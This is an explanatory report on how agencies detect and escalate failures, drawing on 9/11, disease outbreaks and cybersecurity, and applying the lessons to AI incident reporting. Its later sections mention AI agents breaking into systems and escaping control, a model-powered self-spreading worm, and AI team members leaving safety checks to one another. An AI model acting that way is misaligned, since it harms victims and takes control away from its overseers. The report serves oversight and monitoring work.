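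The common explanation that agencies protect their territory seems to fit only some of these failures. FBI headquarters did forbid the Minneapolis agents to give aviation regulators their full report on Moussaoui, and a supervisor got around the order by sending an agent to brief the regulators' local office in person. But the CIA officer who failed to pass on the *Cole* identification was working alongside a friend from the FBI, and Tenet's inaction was closer to respecting the FBI's territory too much than to defending his own.

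Secrecy rules fit the evidence better. The 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?*, its chapter on reform, criticises the "need to know" principle, under which officials share information only with people who have shown they need it. This works if someone can predict who will need what, which nobody could have done in the example of the two lists. Officials could also be punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little.

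The legal barrier known as "the wall", which limited how intelligence could reach criminal investigators, blocked less than its reputation suggests. In late August an FBI agent on the *Cole* case asked to join the search for Mihdhar. An analyst at headquarters told him the wall prevented it, and he replied that "someday someone will die". The 9/11 Commission concluded that she had misunderstood the rules. The agent could have searched under the existing *Cole* case, and the NSA had already approved passing him its information. But the rules were so confusing that refusing looked like the safe choice.

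Keeping separate records also made it hard for agencies to find related information. In June the FBI analyst had searched a shared intelligence database for the Kuala Lumpur meeting and found only the NSA's reports, because the CIA had not distributed its own. The NSA could have worked out Hazmi's surname from its own files in early 2000, and the State Department had a record of his visa, issued in the same city and at almost the same time as Mihdhar's. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight*, the NSA didn't regard researching identities as its job and "waited to be asked".

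None of these barriers explains why the CIA failed to connect what it knew about Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks. In April 2001 it began analysing information about an unidentified plotter called "Mukhtar". In June it received a report that Mohammed was recruiting people to travel to the United States. On 28 August it received a cable giving Mohammed's nickname as Mukhtar. The CIA held all three pieces of information, but it had given responsibility for Mohammed to a branch that caught fugitives, and no unit had the job of working out what new information about him meant.

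The 9/11 Commission lists ten missed opportunities. By a rough count, five are mainly about the CIA failing to give the FBI information, so better sharing would have addressed about half of them. The other five are mainly about officials failing to plan, or to recognise the importance of information they already had. The head of the CIA's clandestine operations told the Commission that everyone involved was responsible for managing the Mihdhar case.

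### Hindsight and failure to adapt

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter would have warned against reading too much into such a list because, as she wrote in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), "a signal is always crystal clear" after the event. She argued that American officials had plenty of signals in 1941 but couldn't pick them out from the irrelevant or misleading information around them.

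Her argument applies well to the Phoenix memo. Its writer was worried mainly about terrorists putting bombs on aircraft, and the Commission didn't believe acting on the memo would have exposed the plot. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, thought a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculation among tens of thousands or more. A supervisor in Minneapolis told headquarters he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center, but nobody has counted how many equally vivid guesses turned out to be wrong.

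The argument is weaker for Mihdhar and Hazmi, because the people involved didn't need hindsight. In June, the New York agents knew that information was missing and asked the right questions. The analyst who found the cable on 21 August had the fragments and understood the cable three weeks before the attacks.

In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that the CIA and FBI failed to adapt after the Cold War even though many people had told them what was wrong. She attributes this to employees who resisted change, politicians who gained little from intelligence reform, and a fragmented federal government that made reform easy to block. In a 2005 article, she counted 340 recommendations for the intelligence agencies in studies published between 1991 and the September 11 attacks, and found that 268 had led to no action.

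Tenet's attempt to change priorities in 1998 supports her argument. He declared in a memo that "we are at war" with al-Qaeda and wanted no resources spared. The director of the NSA thought the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for everybody else.

Zegart's account explains why the weaknesses lasted, but it gives less help in choosing which one to fix, since almost any failure can count as a failure to adapt. It also doesn't easily explain the last weeks of 1999. Police in Jordan had arrested 16 al-Qaeda members, a US customs agent had caught a man bringing explosives across the Canadian border, and the public was already nervous about the new millennium. Information flowed freely, even to local police and airport managers, although the agencies, laws and databases were the same as before.

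The millennium alert didn't last, and it didn't keep the CIA from losing Mihdhar's trail in mid-January 2000. The head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit later suggested that his overworked staff might have let up after the alert.

### The reforms and the 2009 airliner plot

The Commission wanted a network for sharing information and someone in charge of using that information. It proposed making each agency's database searchable by the others, with a record of who had looked at what. To protect spies and methods, officials would separate a report's content from the details of how they obtained it.

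It also proposed a National Counterterrorism Center that would analyse all the evidence, assign tasks and track each case. The existing agencies would still carry out the operations.

According to the Center for Public Integrity, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the counterterrorism centre and a director of national intelligence to coordinate the agencies, and ordered action on sharing terrorism information.

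On 18 November 2009, the father of Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, told officials at the US embassy in Abuja that extremists might be influencing his son, who planned to travel to Yemen. Intelligence agencies separately had fragments of information about an attack that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning, and about a man who later appeared to be Abdulmutallab. On 25 December he tried to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit. The bomb caught fire but did not explode, and the crew restrained him.

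The White House (2010) concluded that analysts at both the CIA and the new centre had access to all of this information before the flight. It attributed the problem to a failure to connect the fragments rather than a lack of sharing, and found that no part of the government had taken responsibility for following up on the threat. Analysts were concentrating on attacks inside Yemen.

The embassy's report on Abdulmutallab did not contain enough evidence by itself to put him on a watchlist that would have stopped him from flying. More evidence existed, but the centre's watchlist staff normally processed what they received without looking for more. The State Department also missed his valid US visa because somebody had misspelled his name.

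John Brennan, the president's counterterrorism adviser, led the review, so he was judging a system he helped to run. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists fourteen points of failure, at least three of which concern access. The CIA did not send reports to all its relevant offices, and it distributed a key report outside the agency only after the attempted bombing. An FBI analyst couldn't open relevant files because her computer profile was misconfigured. Two senators on the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, rejected the claim that information sharing was no longer a problem.

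They were right that it had not gone away. But the committee also found that the CIA and the centre each had the information needed to make the connection, and most of the fourteen points concern people who didn't search, connect or act. Analysts had to check several databases separately and link the results from memory, so they could miss a report they had permission to read.

Congress had made the centre the main organisation for analysing terrorism intelligence, while the CIA kept an overlapping role. The centre told the committee that no single body was solely responsible for combining the intelligence, or accountable for failing to. Its daily threat report tracked only the most serious threats, and no one office examined the rest. Chambliss and Burr welcomed the overlap as a check against mistakes but wanted one agency to bear final responsibility. The centre was a coordinating body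 of the kind Provan and Kenis describe, but its staff didn't believe that combining the intelligence was their job.

### Germany's E. coli outbreak of 2011

Unlike the US agencies, German health offices had no secrets to protect and no history of rivalry in May 2011, when contaminated sprouts caused an outbreak of a dangerous strain of E. coli. About 3,800 people fell ill and more than 50 died. Hundreds developed haemolytic uraemic syndrome (HUS), a complication that can destroy the kidneys.

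In Germany, doctors and laboratories had 24 hours to notify the local health office, which reported to the state, which reported to the Robert Koch Institute, the federal disease-control agency. The institute's job was to look for outbreaks across the country, but the law allowed a report up to 16 days to reach it from the local office.

In Germany's 2011 outbreak of haemolytic uraemic syndrome (HUS), doctors and laboratories in 38 districts had diagnosed 51 cases by 17 May, according to Krause, Frank and colleagues (2012) in *Der HUS-Ausbruch 2011 in Deutschland*. By the next day, health offices had recorded only 17 of them. No office had more than one, and a single case of a rare disease looks like chance.

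*Epidemiological and Ecological Characterization of the EHEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Hamburg* (Tahden, Manitz et al., 2016) gives a slightly different count for Hamburg. By the evening of 18 May, when 147 people in the city were already ill, five local offices had received nine notifications, seven of them for HUS. Hamburg had recorded 21 HUS cases in the previous six years, so seven was about two years' worth. Anyone who saw all the notifications together would probably have been alarmed, but the reports hadn't yet reached the city's central institute.

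The warning came from a doctor at a Hamburg hospital that had admitted three children with HUS. Because all three were at the same hospital, it could report them together to the local health office, which it did on 18 May. The city asked the Robert Koch Institute for help the next day.

*Timeliness of Surveillance during Outbreak of Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infection* (Altmann, Wadl and colleagues, 2011) reports the median delays in the formal chain for HUS cases.

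| Step | Before the outbreak (2003 to April 2011) | Early phase (1–18 May) | After detection (19 May–22 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis to local office | 1 day | 4.5 days | 0 days |
| Local office to federal institute | 7 days | 8 days | 3 days |
| First symptoms to federal institute | 20 days | 12 days | 8 days |

The last step sped up largely because local and state offices agreed on 23 May to send reports every working day. The final column may make reporting look slightly faster than it was, because the study ended on 22 June and left out reports that had not yet arrived. In the early phase, 10 of 14 HUS reports with usable dates missed the 24-hour deadline, perhaps because kidney specialists had little experience of reporting the disease in adults. Altmann and colleagues concluded that without Hamburg's direct call, the federal institute would have detected the outbreak considerably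 later.

On 8 July 2011, the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, adopted a resolution that identified the legal deadlines for passing on reports as a lesson of the outbreak (*Gesetz zur Änderung des Infektionsschutzgesetzes und weiterer Gesetze*, 2011). New deadlines took effect on 29 March 2013. Local offices must now report to the state by the next working day, and the state must tell the federal institute by the working day after that, according to the Landeszentrum Gesundheit Nordrhein-Westfalen, a state health agency. The law also covers passing information from health offices to local food inspectors, according to Infekt Info (2013), a Hamburg bulletin.

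The shorter deadlines would have helped only in part. Even if every local office had forwarded its reports immediately, the federal institute would have known of at most 17 of the 51 diagnosed cases on 18 May, because no health office had received reports of the other 34. Altmann and colleagues wanted doctors and laboratories to enter cases directly into one database that local, state and federal officials could see.

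### What needs an owner

Access to data solved, or would have solved, most of the German problem, because the federal institute had the duty and the methods to find outbreaks and lacked only timely reports. Access helped the US analysts much less in 2009, because their leaders disagreed about whether finding such plots was their job. In 2001 the agencies lacked both access and clear responsibility, so people can still argue about which mattered more.

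The body responsible for combining information doesn't need to command the other agencies. The FBI analyst who connected Mihdhar and Hazmi had no authority over anybody, but she had access to the files and had been asked to look for a link. She couldn't make the search that followed urgent, however, so it became a routine request with a 30-day deadline. The responsible body therefore needs a way to follow up each lead until another agency acts on it or gives a reason for dropping it. Whether it should also direct the response is a separate question.

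The owner also needs staff. The FBI's counterterrorism chief in 2001 told the Commission he wished he'd had 500 analysts studying threats from al-Qaeda's leader instead of two. Software can now do much of the comparing that analysts once did from memory, but it would still produce something like the 106 names in the example, and people would have to investigate them.

AI incident reporting has similar gaps. After an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the victim and the agent's developer may report to different governments. Even if those governments had to exchange reports, someone would still have to notice that the same server name appeared in both, and the AI reporting laws of 2026 don't seem to give anyone that task.

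Developers worry that pooling reports would expose trade secrets, and a central store of unrepaired weaknesses would be an attractive target for hackers. The Commission's idea of separating content from sources could help, because officials can match incidents by times, server names and credentials without knowing how a developer trained its model.

The Commission also warned that its counterterrorism centre might concentrate too much power. An office that can only compare reports and demand answers carries less of that risk, but other agencies can ignore it more easily.

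Small failures may be the hardest to connect. If pharmacies in five states each reported one odd set of orders by the same AI agent, each state's pharmacy board would see what looked like a billing problem, much as Hamburg's local offices each saw one or two sick patients.

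## Do many independent watchers notice trouble sooner than one?

Several watchers usually notice trouble sooner than one, but only if they look at different evidence. Public health and cybersecurity are good tests of this, because people in both fields measure how long problems go unnoticed. Many of those watching for AI failures look at the same evidence, because they depend on what developers disclose and what newspapers print.

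### The argument for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that organisations need safety margins, though reformers often treat two agencies with the same duty as a waste of money. He gave the example of an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. He also wrote that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect error (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). An office working alone has nothing to compare its results with. Jonathan Bendor developed the argument in *Parallel Systems* (1985), a study of overlapping public transport agencies in American cities.

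Suppose three organisations watch for failures in the same AI model, and each catches half of them. If they work independently, all three miss a failure only one time in eight, so together they catch 87.5%. (This is the polyarchy formula, applied to noticing a failure instead of passing on a report.) But if all three rely on the developer's reports, and the developer reports half of its failures, together they catch 50%, the same as one alone.

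Independence affects speed in the same way. Suppose each watcher takes 60 days on average to notice a failure and is equally likely to notice it on any given day. The first of three independent watchers will notice after about 20 days on average. If they are all waiting for the developer's announcement, the average stays at 60 days no matter how many watchers there are.

Real watchers usually share some of their evidence. If three watchers each catch half of all failures, and they share a source for half of the failures and work independently on the rest, together they catch about 69%. If all three rely entirely on the developer's reports, they catch 50%, and more readers of those reports would add nothing. A fourth watcher who catches only one failure in five, but from separate evidence, would raise the total to 60%.

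### How long outbreaks go unnoticed

Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, studied 347 disease outbreaks that the World Health Organization (WHO) had reported. They measured the time from the first symptoms or medical visit to the earliest evidence that anyone had discovered the outbreak, and to the first public report. The median time was 20 days to discovery, 32 days to the first public report and 49 days to the WHO's own report.

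| Outbreaks | Median days to discovery | Median days to public report |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 32 |
| Africa | 27 | 43 |
| Western Pacific | 5 | 19 |
| Most democratic quarter of countries | 17 | 23 |
| Least democratic quarter of countries | 10 | 32.5 |

In the least democratic countries, people discovered outbreaks quickly, but the public heard about them roughly three weeks later. In the most democratic countries, the gap was about six days. These gaps are crude estimates made by subtracting one median from another, and Kluberg and colleagues found no clear trend across all four groups of countries. But the pattern is what one would expect if some governments know about an outbreak and prefer not to say so. The first reports of SARS in 2003 came more than two months after the first cases were discovered, when over 300 people in China already had the disease.

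Over the period, the delay before discovery shrank by about 5.5% a year and the delay before public reporting by 2.5%. Chan and colleagues, who had used the same method on outbreaks up to 2009, found faster improvement, at 7.3% and 6.2%, so progress had slowed. The public still heard about a typical outbreak in Africa 43 days after it started. Adhiambo gives the same figure in a news report on the earlier study.

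The study can't show that the internet sped up discovery by giving the world many more watchers, because countries were also getting richer during these years and SARS had frightened governments into improving their systems. Kluberg and colleagues tested one popular explanation, the international health rules that took effect in June 2007. Discovery was much faster after that date, but the contrast was even sharper when they split the data at June 2005, two years before the rules applied. The data also include only outbreaks that the WHO eventually reported, so an outbreak that nobody ever identified does not lengthen the average delay. The known AI incidents of 2026 have the same bias, since they leave out any that nobody identified.

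### What unofficial reports changed

Under its 1969 rules, the WHO could use only information that governments provided (Baker and Fidler, 2006, *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*). After smallpox was eradicated, those rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments often failed to report even these because they feared losing trade and tourism.

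ProMED, an email service started in 1994, lets doctors, vets and members of the public report disease without going through governments. Specialists screen and comment on each report before posting it to a list that now reaches more than 90,000 people, according to *Infectious disease outbreaks among forcibly displaced persons*, an analysis of ProMED's archive. Canada's health ministry built another system, GPHIN, to search news reports automatically.

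In 1997 the WHO set up a team to check such reports. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) covers the team's first two years, when it circulated reports of 246 outbreaks to health officials. The team first heard of 71% of these outbreaks from unofficial sources such as the media, email groups and charities. This was true even for cholera, plague and yellow fever, which governments had a legal duty to report.

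The team received its first report a median of 18 days after an outbreak began, and the delay was similar for official and unofficial sources. Extra watchers may still have added speed as well as coverage, because the comparison is between different outbreaks and includes only the 55% with a known start date. It can't show when a government would have reported an outbreak that ProMED's readers found first, or whether it would have reported it at all. For some of those 71%, the delay without unofficial reports would probably have been much longer than 18 days.

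Unofficial reports were useful because a team had the job of checking them. It asked WHO staff in the region to confirm the details with the country's health authorities, and usually settled important cases within 48 hours. Only two of the 246 outbreaks on its list turned out to be unfounded, partly because the team had already discarded most of the reports it received.

That filtering takes work. *International Epidemic Intelligence at the Institut de Veille Sanitaire, France* describes GPHIN as the quickest of the sources it compared, but staff at the French public health institute had to read 500 to 2,000 GPHIN reports a day. Many early reports are also vague. *Early Detection of Public Health Emergencies of International Concern* (Rolland, Lazarus and colleagues, 2020) found 371 reports of undiagnosed diseases on ProMED between 2007 and 2018, only 34% of which later received a diagnosis.

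The rules that countries adopted in 2005 gave this practice a legal basis. They let the WHO use information from any source and require a government to respond within 24 hours when the WHO asks it to verify an event. A government's silence can therefore no longer keep the WHO from acting on what others have seen. Baker and Fidler expected this to help most in countries with weak surveillance, where unofficial sources can be faster than the government.

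An AI regulator with a similar power could have taken Transluce's evidence about the Education Department website straight to OpenAI and expected an answer the next day.

### The 7-1-7 target

Health officials increasingly judge their systems by a target that Frieden and colleagues proposed in 2021. A country has seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the public health authorities and seven days to complete early responses, such as laboratory tests and treatment measures. An outbreak counts as detected once somebody records the event in any system, even if they don't yet understand it. This makes the target easier to meet than one that counts the days until somebody recognises a failure.

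*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Thailand later applied it nationwide, and *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) assessed 1,435 events there from January 2024 to June 2025.

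| Target | Five countries (41 events) | Thailand (1,435 events) |
|---|---|---|
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
| Notified within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Responded within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| Met all three | 27% | 50% |

The two columns don't give a fair comparison between countries, because the events were selected differently. Officials in the five countries chose events that represented their main risks and had usable records, whereas the Thai study included nearly every infectious disease event that met the national criteria, many of them routine.

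Thailand's results also show that a country can do fairly well at every step and still miss at least one target in about half of its outbreaks. If the three steps were unrelated, Thailand's success rates would multiply to about 51%, almost exactly the share of events that met all three targets.

Bochner and colleagues' findings on the causes of delay are more useful for deciding where to put watchers. Officials identified 41 obstacles to detection, and 25 of them were in health facilities or the community. The most common was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Obstacles to notification arose most often in the middle of the hierarchy, in district and state offices. Another analyst in the national capital would have done little about either problem.

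In Thailand, aid workers at a camp saw a diarrhoea outbreak but used the wrong channel to contact local health staff, which delayed its detection. Officials found the problem during the country's trial of 7-1-7 and promptly introduced rules for sharing data. Hiring more watchers would have been the wrong fix, because the aid workers had already seen the outbreak.

### PulseNet and the small cluster

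Each watcher may see too little of a problem to recognise it, as Hamburg's local health offices did in 2011. PulseNet, a US network that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates, is designed for this situation. Its 83 state and federal laboratories test bacteria from people with food poisoning and compare the DNA fingerprints. If patients in five states have the same strain, they probably ate the same product.

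The laboratories see different patients, so their evidence is independent, but they all record it the same way. According to *PulseNet*, an article on the network's methods, the laboratories use the same technique to tell strains apart and store the results in a national database that every member can search at any time. The network tests over 75,000 samples a year. Without the common method, staff would have unconnected reports, as the CIA and FBI did in 2001.

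A 2018 outbreak illustrates what the network adds. On 5 February, staff at a state laboratory in Iowa noticed an unusual number of samples arriving for *Salmonella* tests. Investigators traced the illness to packaged chicken salad, and by 9 February the grocery chain had removed it from its Iowa stores. PulseNet then helped to link 265 cases in eight states, as *Public Health Response to Multistate Salmonella Typhimurium Outbreak* describes. Iowa had 240 of them, enough to detect the outbreak on its own. The other seven states had only 25 between them, so each could have mistaken its cases for unrelated illnesses.

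Robert Scharff, Craig Hedberg and their colleagues estimated PulseNet's effect using data from 1994 to 2009. States joined at different times and uploaded different amounts of data, so the researchers could compare illness rates by level of participation. They concluded that each year the network prevents about 276,000 illnesses, saves $507 million in medical bills and lost productivity, and costs $7.3 million, according to Ohio State University's *EHE's Robert Scharff examines impact of CDC's PulseNet*.

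Little of this comes from catching outbreaks faster. In a separate model, quicker recalls prevented about 19,800 illnesses a year, a benefit worth $37 million. Scharff attributes most of the rest to companies that cleaned up their factories because they now expected investigators to trace an outbreak back to them.

The large figure is less certain than the small one because states that uploaded more data may also have had better food inspectors, and the two effects are hard to separate completely. The CDC also helped fund the study, and some of its staff were co-authors. Still, the recall savings alone are about five times what the network costs, so PulseNet looks worthwhile even without counting its effect on companies. The CDC still cites 270,000 illnesses a year on its PulseNet page, though the data behind the estimate are now more than 15 years old.

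If the same thing happened with AI, linking incidents might help most before any incident occurs, because a developer that expected outsiders to connect a strange form submission to its model would have more reason to check its own records first.

### Intruders in computer networks

Security companies measure "dwell time", the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before anyone notices. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the targeted attacks the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, and an outside organisation told them in 34%. In the remaining 14%, the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom.

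Outsiders therefore raised the alarm in about a third of cases, even though these victims could afford a specialist investigator. That share was down from 43% in 2024, so companies seem to be getting better at monitoring their own systems.

Intrusions lasted a median of 25 days when an outsider raised the alarm and nine when the victim did, according to a news article reposted on longform.social. Victims find the obvious break-ins in the first few days, which leaves outsiders with the ones that victims missed, so the longer median doesn't mean that outsiders are slow. Without the outsiders, those intrusions would have lasted even longer.

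Attackers who want to stay hidden go undetected for much longer than the median. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by a Mandiant executive (Kutscher, 2026), puts the median at 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans hired as IT workers under false identities. Intrusions that used the stealthy tool BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. Many companies keep security logs for only 90 days, so by the time somebody notices, the evidence of how the intruder got in is gone. Anthropic could find its January break-in months later only because it had kept the transcripts.

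IBM's annual survey gives a much larger number, an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). That figure includes containment time, and a few very long cases raise an average more than a median. The sample is also different, covering 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. Anyone who compares AI detection delays with "the cybersecurity average" should say which figure they mean.

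### When extra watchers backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons:

- Common-mode error: the guards can all fail for the same reason, and an extra guard can introduce a new way to fail.
- Social shirking: each guard relaxes because the others are watching.
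- Overcompensation: people who feel better protected take bigger risks.

Shared failures usually make extra watchers useless rather than harmful, as in the example where all three rely on the developer. Extra watchers become harmful when each one also brings a new danger. If one guard in 1,000 would help a thief, a team of ten has about a 1% chance of including one, and a team of 100 has nearly a 10% chance.

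Shirking has to be severe before it cancels out the benefit of extra watchers. In the example of three independent watchers, each would have to go from catching half of all failures to catching about one in five before the group did worse than one careful watcher. That is a large drop, but it could happen if each of them believes that somebody else is doing the real work. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticised earlier theories for treating each agency's behaviour as fixed, when agencies can choose how hard to try.

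Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. Common-mode error could make the system less secure. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse, while overcompensation did not cause the system to backfire. A simulation mostly shows what follows from its assumptions, so this is better evidence about which parts of Sagan's argument are internally consistent than about how real guards behave.

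Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security, accepted the risks and added some of his own, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team. But he noted in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that these arguments prove only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. This seems right, and it applies to AI too. The practical question is what a new watcher would see that the existing ones can't, and what access it would need.

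Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why groups of AI agents sometimes behave less safely than one agent working alone. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference arose because agents in a team checked less and left problems to the others. Having the agents criticise one another's work did not reliably fix this, but making one of them responsible for safety did. This is only a distant analogy for government agencies, but the American analysts in 2009 lacked a similar assignment of responsibility.

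### Who watches AI systems

Public databases are the most visible monitors of AI. The AI Incident Database had 1,200 incidents by October 2025, drawn from about 5,300 reports, mostly in the media. Most of these incidents cannot be checked against an official record, but self-driving car collisions in California can, because the state requires companies that test the cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days.

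In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two sources from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. Allowing for slow reporting raised it to 0.20, which could still be chance. When the researchers used each series to judge whether the problem was rare, growing or stable, the two agreed in 15% of months, against about 10% expected by chance.

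This result weakens the case for using news reports as an early warning system. It somewhat understates the database's value, because the database was never meant to list every minor crash, and a fatal crash matters more than ten minor ones. The database was more useful when people who knew the industry read the individual reports. From these, Abraham and colleagues could identify when Waymo began testing in California and when its rival Cruise expanded and then withdrew.

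The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database both depend on the news, so they are closer to one watcher than two. They can also repeat each other's claims. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post on the database's website saying that fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) had become a standard business model. Four days later, *The Guardian* ran an article whose headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". A monitor that scans the news could easily log that article as new confirmation.

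None of the ten AI failures of 2026 described earlier is known to have been first noticed through a database. The outsiders who noticed first had their own evidence. Hugging Face had its servers, and the UK's AI Security Institute had the records of its tests.

Outside evaluators are often less independent than they look, because the developer controls what they can see. METR and Redwood Research had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI, but the company limited them to one week in July, so they could not have found the earlier warnings however carefully they worked. Independent judgement is valuable, especially when a company has misread its own data, but it doesn't replace independent evidence.

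An outside tester can also be a source of common-mode failure. Anthropic and Meta each took the sensible precaution of hiring a specialist, but both hired Irregular, so one fault in its tests was enough to affect both companies.

AI developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In principle it could work like PulseNet, with each company posting the traces left by escaped agents and the others searching their records for a match.

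Whether the members used it this way in 2026 isn't publicly known. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, observe that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers quickly found similar incidents of their own. One company's news prompted others to search, which is encouraging for sharing in general but less so for the forum, because the news was public. Members also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a network of large developers doesn't hear directly from victims.

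When a company publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, anyone can use the model on their own computers, and the developer can't see what they do with it. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover everyone who supplies or deploys an AI system, and to take less effort. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that models with published weights could power a worm (a program that copies itself from one device to another) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the people running the infected machines would probably notice first.

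Violet Turri (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, suggests a federal database with mandatory reporting and a channel that removes names so that engineers can describe failures without fear of punishment. She also suggests linking incident reports to public registers that list what each AI system does and who is responsible for it.

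A wholesaler who receives fifteen odd orders in a day may not know that an AI agent sent them, let alone which company made it. The register would help with this problem. Disease reporting mostly doesn't have it, because a doctor who sees three children with kidney failure knows whom to call and roughly what to say.

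## What decides whether a report is passed to a higher level?

Whether a report is passed to a higher level usually depends on a reporting threshold, the rule that defines which events people must report or escalate. The wording of that rule can matter more than whether agencies form a hierarchy or a network, because an event below the threshold may never reach either. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below their state's threshold, so it made no difference how well the state would have handled a report.

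A threshold for passing on a report sets how serious an event must be and how sure someone must be about it. The AI laws set both bars high, because most of them require a report only after harm has occurred. Health and nuclear officials have been writing thresholds for longer, and theirs mostly don't require harm.

### Thresholds for outbreaks, banks and reactors

The International Health Regulations, the same 2005 rules that let the WHO act on unofficial reports, also set out when a government must notify the WHO. Officials answer four questions about an event:

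- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the WHO of a health event if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes: Is the public health impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions? It must always notify for smallpox, SARS, wild polio and any new subtype of human influenza, even for a single case. Officials who don't know enough to answer the questions can consult the WHO without formally notifying it.

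This test can be met without any deaths. For example, a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases near a busy airport could be both unexpected and likely to spread even if every patient was recovering.

Requiring two yes answers out of four is a compromise between missing outbreaks and reporting everything. Suppose officials would answer yes to each question 70% of the time for a dangerous outbreak and 10% of the time for a minor one, and that the answers are independent. If one yes were enough, governments would report 99% of the dangerous outbreaks but also 34% of the minor ones. If four were required, they would report only 24% of the dangerous ones. With two, they would report 92% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the minor ones. In practice, the answers are linked because a serious outbreak is also more likely to spread, so the test probably distinguishes dangerous outbreaks from minor ones less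 well than this.

The fourth question is awkward because the prospect of trade restrictions is both a reason to notify and the main reason a government might not want to.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial companies, relies much more on numbers. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists several of its thresholds: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and a cost above €100,000. An incident generally counts as major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two such thresholds. Staff can check most of these quickly, but an incident that lasts 23 hours and affects 99,000 clients can fall just below two of them.

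DORA also requires companies to add up incidents that have the same root cause. If a similar rule had applied to the pharmacy chain, its agent's fifteen small orders would have counted as one $60,000 failure.

In 1986, the Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl disaster only after Sweden had detected the radiation. Countries adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents later that year. It requires a government to notify others if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and if it may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The convention doesn't define how much radiation matters, so the country where the accident happened makes that judgement, even though it has the most reason to be embarrassed by a report.

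### Testing thresholds on real AI incidents

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether thresholds like these would catch real AI failures. They collected 27 possible criteria from AI rules and from other fields, then kept those that recurred across several sources and that officials could apply in practice. The result is a flowchart for deciding whether an incident needs an international response:

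1. Did AI help to cause the event, and how confident are the assessors?
2. Does an existing rule exclude it, as many do for military AI?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, whether or not anyone has suffered harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
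5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 on the scale)?
6. Does containing it take more than one country?
7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near miss expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

An incident falls into one of three groups. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. Gomez and colleagues then worked through ten incidents.

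| Incident | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users make sexualised deepfakes of real people with Grok | Escalate | Severity, once counted together |
| ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate | Severity, once counted together |
| Russian-funded campaigns spread AI-written fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders, irreversible damage |
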